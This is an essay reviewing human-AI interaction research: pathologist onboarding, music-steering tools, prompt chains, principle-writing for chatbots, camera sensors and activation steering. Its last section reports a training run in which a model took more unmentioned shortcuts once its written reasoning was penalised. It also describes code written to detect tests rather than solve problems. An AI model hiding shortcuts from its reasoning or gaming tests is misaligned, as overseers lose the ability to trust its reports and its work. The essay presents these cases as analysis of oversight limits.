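In *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues (2020) had 20 general pathologists each grade the same 240 biopsies twice, once with the assistant and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers compared the grades with the majority opinion of specialists in urologic pathology.

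The pathologists agreed with the specialists on 69.7% of biopsies without the assistant and 75.3% with it. On group 1 biopsies, the subject of the onboarding advice, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. These results are much stronger evidence than SMILY's ratings because they measure decisions. But the pathologists read the onboarding materials before they began, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the materials and how much from the assistant.

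In the interview *AI Improves Accuracy of Prostate Cancer Grading*, Steiner (2020) said that the pathologists could often, but not always, ignore the assistant's errors, and that researchers still needed better ways to minimise overreliance. Steiner also noted that the trial used past cases under controlled conditions. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) examined AI assistance in British hospitals in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. Their co-authors include staff of Paige, a company that develops AI for pathology.

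The case study contains a rough test of the advice. Of the 17 pathologists who completed the feedback, nine mentioned the group 1 or 2 strategy. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight (p = 0.003). Without the assistant, the difference was not significant (71% and 69%, p = 0.48), so those who mentioned the strategy were not clearly better pathologists to begin with.

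Cai and colleagues made the comparison after the fact, and they say it can't establish that the strategy caused the difference. Careful people may be more likely both to remember instructions and to use an assistant well. Pathologists who had seen the advice help during the trial might also have been more likely to mention it afterwards. A fairer test would give the strategy to a randomly chosen half of the pathologists and keep everything else the same.

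Even if the advice works, getting doctors to remember it is hard. The team sent a short summary every week for eight weeks, and almost half of the respondents still didn't mention the strategy. One respondent found it hard to absorb the materials before seeing how people used the tools.

### Later work on introducing clinicians to AI

In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) built on *Hello AI* in stroke rehabilitation. They wrote a tutorial for a system that assesses how well patients perform their exercises, then interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about it. The tutorial covered the training data, a standard accuracy score and three kinds of explanation for individual assessments. The explanations showed which measurements had counted most, how the measurements would have to change for the system to give a different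 answer, and which earlier examples were similar.

As in the case study, a score alone was not enough. Participants also wanted benchmarks to compare it with and an account of the system's practical benefits. They build trust with colleagues over time, so they asked for trial runs in which they could give the system feedback and refine its goals. Trial runs might also help with the memory problem, because doctors would get the advice while using the tool. But the study relied on interviews, so it didn't measure whether people trained this way make better decisions.

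For *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), Sheng, Shi and colleagues reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals. The reasons given for some designs came mainly from the designers' own views, so the researchers also interviewed 12 practitioners. They highlight outside evidence, such as medical literature, and information about a model's training data as support for clinicians' decisions.

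Researchers at MIT have automated part of the training with a system that teaches radiologists when to use an AI's advice. The philanthropic organisation Community Jameel describes the system in *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*. David Sontag, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors who use AI to make treatment decisions might first have to complete similar training, and that medical education and the design of clinical trials may need to change as a result.

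## How did the focus move from explaining classifiers to steering language models?

Between the SMILY paper in 2019 and the onboarding case study in 2021, Cai also worked on AI that composes music. Unlike a diagnosis, a piece of music can't be checked against a correct answer, so the main question is whether users can get the music they want. Her later work on tools for language models also focused on whether users could get the output they wanted.

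### Steering a musical model

The Bach Doodle, a 2019 web app, let anyone write a few notes, which a neural network then completed as four-part harmony in the style of Bach. For *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 people with little or no training in composition use a similar tool. It wrote so much at once that people struggled to find the note that sounded wrong. One participant, who had composed a dark, suspenseful phrase, complained that the additions turned it into restaurant music.

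The team then built Cococo, which adds controls to an existing model called Coconet. Users choose which of the four voices the model should write and for which part of the piece. They can compare several versions and move sliders to ask for music that is happier or sadder, more conventional or more surprising, or closer to an example.

Some of these sliders use what the team calls a soft prior. For each note, Coconet gives every pitch a probability, and the slider supplies a second set of probabilities that favours what the user asked for. The software multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1:

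$$p_{\text{adjusted}} \propto p_{\text{model}} \times p_{\text{prior}}$$

Suppose the model gives E a probability of 0.3, E flat 0.6 and F 0.1. The user's example has an E at that point, so the "similar" setting gives the three notes weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.18, 0.12 and 0.02, which rescale to about 56%, 38% and 6%. This makes E the most likely note without retraining the model, but E flat can still be the most likely if the surrounding music leads the model to give it a high enough probability.

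In the main study, 21 novices each composed one piece with Cococo and one with an interface that lacked the new tools but still let them erase any passage and have the model refill it. On a 7-point scale, they rated their control at 5.9 with Cococo and 3.5 with the other interface, and the system's comprehensibility at 5.3 and 3.2. With Cococo, they also trusted the AI more and felt more strongly that the music was theirs.

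Louie and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of soft priors from the effect of having more controls. They also left it to later studies to have experts judge the music and check whether the sliders pushed it in the intended direction.

Some participants used the controls to learn how the model behaved. One moved the similarity slider to its extreme, got four identical passages, then gradually moved it back to see what changed. Others came away with a poor understanding of the model. When the results were bad, some blamed the notes they had written, because they couldn't tell their own mistakes from the model's.

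People with more experience also broke the work into parts. *AI Song Contest* (Koops, Newton-Rex and Dinculescu, 2020), which Cai co-wrote, examined 13 teams of musicians and developers that each wrote a song with AI, and found that many took a modular approach. Cai's publication list links the study to a 2020 MIT Technology Review article about how writing a pop song reveals what makes AI hard to use.

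### Splitting a task into a chain of prompts

A large language model continues the text it is given, called the prompt. Depending on the prompt, the same model can translate, summarise or brainstorm. This makes the model flexible but hard to correct. When a long prompt gives a disappointing result, the user could reword any part of it but has little evidence of which part caused the problem.

Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*, proposed splitting a task into several calls to the model, each working on the output of an earlier one. Their main example starts with blunt feedback about a man called Alex, who puts too much text on his slides, wanders from topic to topic and doesn't engage his audience. When they asked for a friendly version with suggestions in a single prompt, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph that didn't offer concrete advice on all three problems. The chain has three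 steps:

| Step | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The original feedback | A list of three problems |
| Suggest | One problem at a time, such as too much text | Suggestions, such as using more graphics |
| Compose | The problems and suggestions | One friendly paragraph |

Users can edit the text between steps. If the model suggests that Alex read from an outline, the user can change this to "emphasise main points" before the last step runs. They can also reword a step's instructions or rearrange the steps.

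A chain lets users see the data passed between calls. The last call in this example doesn't receive the original feedback, so a suggestion that the user deletes can't influence the paragraph. Most explanations can't guarantee this, because they only describe a computation, whereas the list of suggestions is the next call's actual input. But the chain doesn't show what happens within each call, such as why the model suggested graphics or how much weight it gave each suggestion when writing the paragraph.

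Twenty people who were not machine-learning specialists tested the idea. Ten rewrote the feedback to Alex, and ten made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Everyone did their task twice, once with a chain and once with Sandbox, a single text box for prompts and results. Both ran on the same model, and the researchers supplied working prompts for each.

| Measure | Chain | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
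| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Help in thinking through the task (out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Satisfaction that the result met the goal (out of 7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Runs repeated with no real change to the text | 36% | 51% |
| Edits that refined the model's text | 77% | 41% |
| Edits that threw the model's text away | 18% | 45% |

Participants also rated the chain as more transparent, meaning that the system showed how it reached its result and they could roughly track its progress. That standard is much easier to meet than enabling people to predict what the model will do next.

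Wu and colleagues also measured the quality of the work by having two outsiders compare each participant's two results without knowing which interface had produced each. They preferred the chain's result 85% and 80% of the time. This is better evidence than a feeling of control, but it doesn't show that seeing the steps helped. The researchers had designed the chains, and a good plan can improve a result even if nobody looks at the intermediate text. They could have tested this with another group that used the same chains with the intermediate outputs hidden.

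Some people learned about the model by comparing steps. One person making flashcards noticed that the model wrote more useful sentences for "accommodation" than for "topics related to public transportation", which hinted that it did better with a simple keyword. But nine participants found chains more complex and harder to learn, and four weren't sure how changing one step would affect the final result.

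### Turning reactions into principles

A chain suits a task whose steps are known in advance. A chatbot's designer can't plan every conversation but can give the chatbot rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, developers write principles and train a model on responses rewritten to follow them. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) instead puts the principles into the chatbot's prompt, where they take effect without training.

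Their tool shows three possible replies at each turn, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. After praise or criticism, a language model offers three possible reasons, and the user picks one or writes their own. The model then turns that reason into a principle. After a rewrite, the model describes how the new version differs from the old one, then derives a principle from the difference.

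For example, one participant told a holiday-planning chatbot about a week in Japan, and it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. The participant complained that it had ignored the user's interests. The tool turned this complaint into a principle that the chatbot should ask about interests before giving an itinerary.

In the study, 14 professionals who had written prompts before spent 20 minutes on one chatbot with the full tool and 20 minutes on another with a reduced version. The reduced version showed one reply at a time and left them to write the principles themselves. With the full tool, they rated their principles as better at guiding the chatbot (5.79 against 4.0 out of 7) and reported less mental effort (3.0 against 5.21).

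They also wrote more principles, an average of 6.78 per chatbot compared with 4.42. This is measured behaviour, but only of how much people wrote. Participants thought the chatbot followed the principles better, but the researchers didn't count how often it did. More rules can also make a chatbot worse. One person asked for at least ten recommendations and later for exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between the two. Another praised a reply for asking about the user's budget, after which the chatbot asked only about that.

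The tool may also lead people to give reasons that aren't their own. Of the 40 principles that came from praise, 37 began with a reason the model had suggested. One participant disliked a reply without knowing why, and said the suggestions supplied "at least one of many potential reasons". A principle written this way is easy to read and edit, but it may not capture what the person was reacting to.

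### Building a sensor from separate checks

In *Gensors*, Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of small, separate steps to home cameras. A parent might ask for an alert when a toddler could damage something. Gensors can break this request into criteria, each a short question such as whether any objects are likely to fall. The parent can add criteria, illustrate them with pictures or switch them off.

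Every few seconds, a fast model answers each question separately about the latest camera frames. The interface shows a green or red label for each answer, with a short explanation. A second model then uses these answers to give a verdict. Users can replace the second model with a simple rule, such as requiring every criterion to pass. With such a rule, anyone can work out the verdict from the labels, but they still can't see how the first model chose each label.

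Twelve of the researchers' colleagues each built two sensors at home, one for a cluttered desk and one for dangers to a toddler. They used Gensors for one and a single editable prompt for the other. They rated their control at 6.26 out of 7 with Gensors and 4.5 with the prompt, and their understanding of what the model could detect at 6.08 with Gensors and 4.17 with the prompt. Their ratings of how well they felt able to test the sensor did not differ significantly.

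The researchers also watched people find and fix faults. One participant switched off everything except the criterion that counted objects, and found that it had counted at least eight on the desk but hadn't classed them as clutter. The participant fixed this by adding that more than four objects meant clutter. Another participant, using the single prompt, kept changing the wording to try to make the sensor notice an empty can, and couldn't tell whether the problem was the wording or the model.

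These examples show how people worked, but the study doesn't report how often the finished sensors were right. The researchers could have asked each participant to label photographs of their own desk and then compared those labels with the sensor's outputs. People felt more in control of their sensors, but without a test like this, we don't know whether they built better ones.

The explanations could be unstable too. The model might label the same desk "cluttered" in one run and "uncluttered" in the next, with a different reason each time. One participant saw it alternate between reporting too many papers and just a few. Three people took these changes to mean that the model was unsure and used them as a cue to refine their instructions. The changes helped them even though at least some of the explanations must have been wrong.

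### Was there really a shift?

Cai's work on explanation overlapped with her work on steering. SMILY's sliders already gave doctors a way to understand an algorithm by controlling it, and the music tools came out before the onboarding case study. The change in where the controls act is clearer.

Wu and colleagues describe earlier work, citing the music tools and a paper on SMILY, as "exposing knobs within a model", and propose treating whole runs of a model as the things to control. In ConstitutionMaker and Gensors, users similarly change the text or pictures that go into a model and seldom need to know anything about its internal values. One advantage of a chain is that it can work with any model that can follow prompts, whereas a concept slider needs access to a network's internal representations.

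Gensors is the most recent paper listed on Cai's Google research page. The page also lists MobileMaker (2024), which lets people testing an AI prototype on a phone revise it in ordinary language. The 16 participants felt more fulfilled as active contributors, but being able to revise the prototype may have limited their feedback to changes that seemed feasible.

Other researchers have continued to work on the controls. In activation steering, they add a vector to a language model's internal values while it is running. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that methods for finding concepts inside networks are well suited to steering, and cite the 2019 SMILY tools paper alongside later work on steering networks. Both co-wrote the SMILY paper and the paper that introduced TCAV, so they are describing research they helped to start.

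The arithmetic is similar. SMILY adds a multiple of a concept's direction to a query, and activation steering adds a vector $u$ to the model's internal values $h$:

$$h' = h + u$$

But SMILY's network has already finished processing the image when the slider moves the query, and the search can return only real images from its database. A language model still has to compute its next word from the altered values, so too large a change can spoil the text. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this oversteering in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They limit it by penalising a vector according to how much it changes the probabilities of the next words, because two vectors of the same length can have very different effects.

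Entesari and colleagues' version of steering is mathematically even closer to Cococo's soft priors. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities by a prior has the same effect as adding a number to each score, and their vectors also change the scores by addition. Cococo's users choose the direction of the change with a slider, whereas Entesari and colleagues' method searches for vectors that increase the reward from an external evaluator.

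### When the text doesn't show what the model is doing

Moving control into text has a serious weakness because a model's readable text need not show what it is doing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

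Applying this result to Cai's position is an inference, since none of these tools trains a model on what it writes about itself. The objection is weakest against the data in a chain, because the next call receives that text, and stronger against the explanations in Gensors. Liu and colleagues write that models can "explain their thought processes", but an explanation that a model generates along with its answer may be no more faithful than any other plausible text.

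Viégas and Wattenberg also doubt that conversation is enough. They describe a conversation with ChatGPT in Portuguese, where speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. Viégas and Wattenberg suspect the model keeps a hidden estimate of the user's gender in every language, even those whose grammar doesn't reveal it. They would like chatbots to have dashboards that display such estimates and perhaps let people adjust them.

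A possible reply is that users can check steering by its outcomes. This is an inference from Cai's papers, not an argument Cai is known to have made. The person rewriting Alex's feedback can read the paragraph and see whether it is friendly, and the owner of a desk sensor can put a can on the desk and see whether the verdict changes. Neither needs a faithful account of the model's computation to find out whether the change worked.

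This reply holds only when people can recognise a bad outcome and are likely to see one. A programmer may ask a model for code that passes a set of tests, and the model may write code that detects those tests without solving the problem. The result looks right because the code passes. A toddler sensor's worst mistake is to give no alert when the child is in danger, since a parent can't distinguish this from the sensor staying silent because the room is safe.

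Gensors partly addresses this by suggesting tests. For a sensor that looks for choking hazards, it suggested hiding part of a small object, such as a coin, behind something larger. Such tests help with dangers that the user has thought of or the model has suggested, but a parent can't stage every dangerous scene. A sensor that works in one bedroom may also rely on something peculiar to that room.
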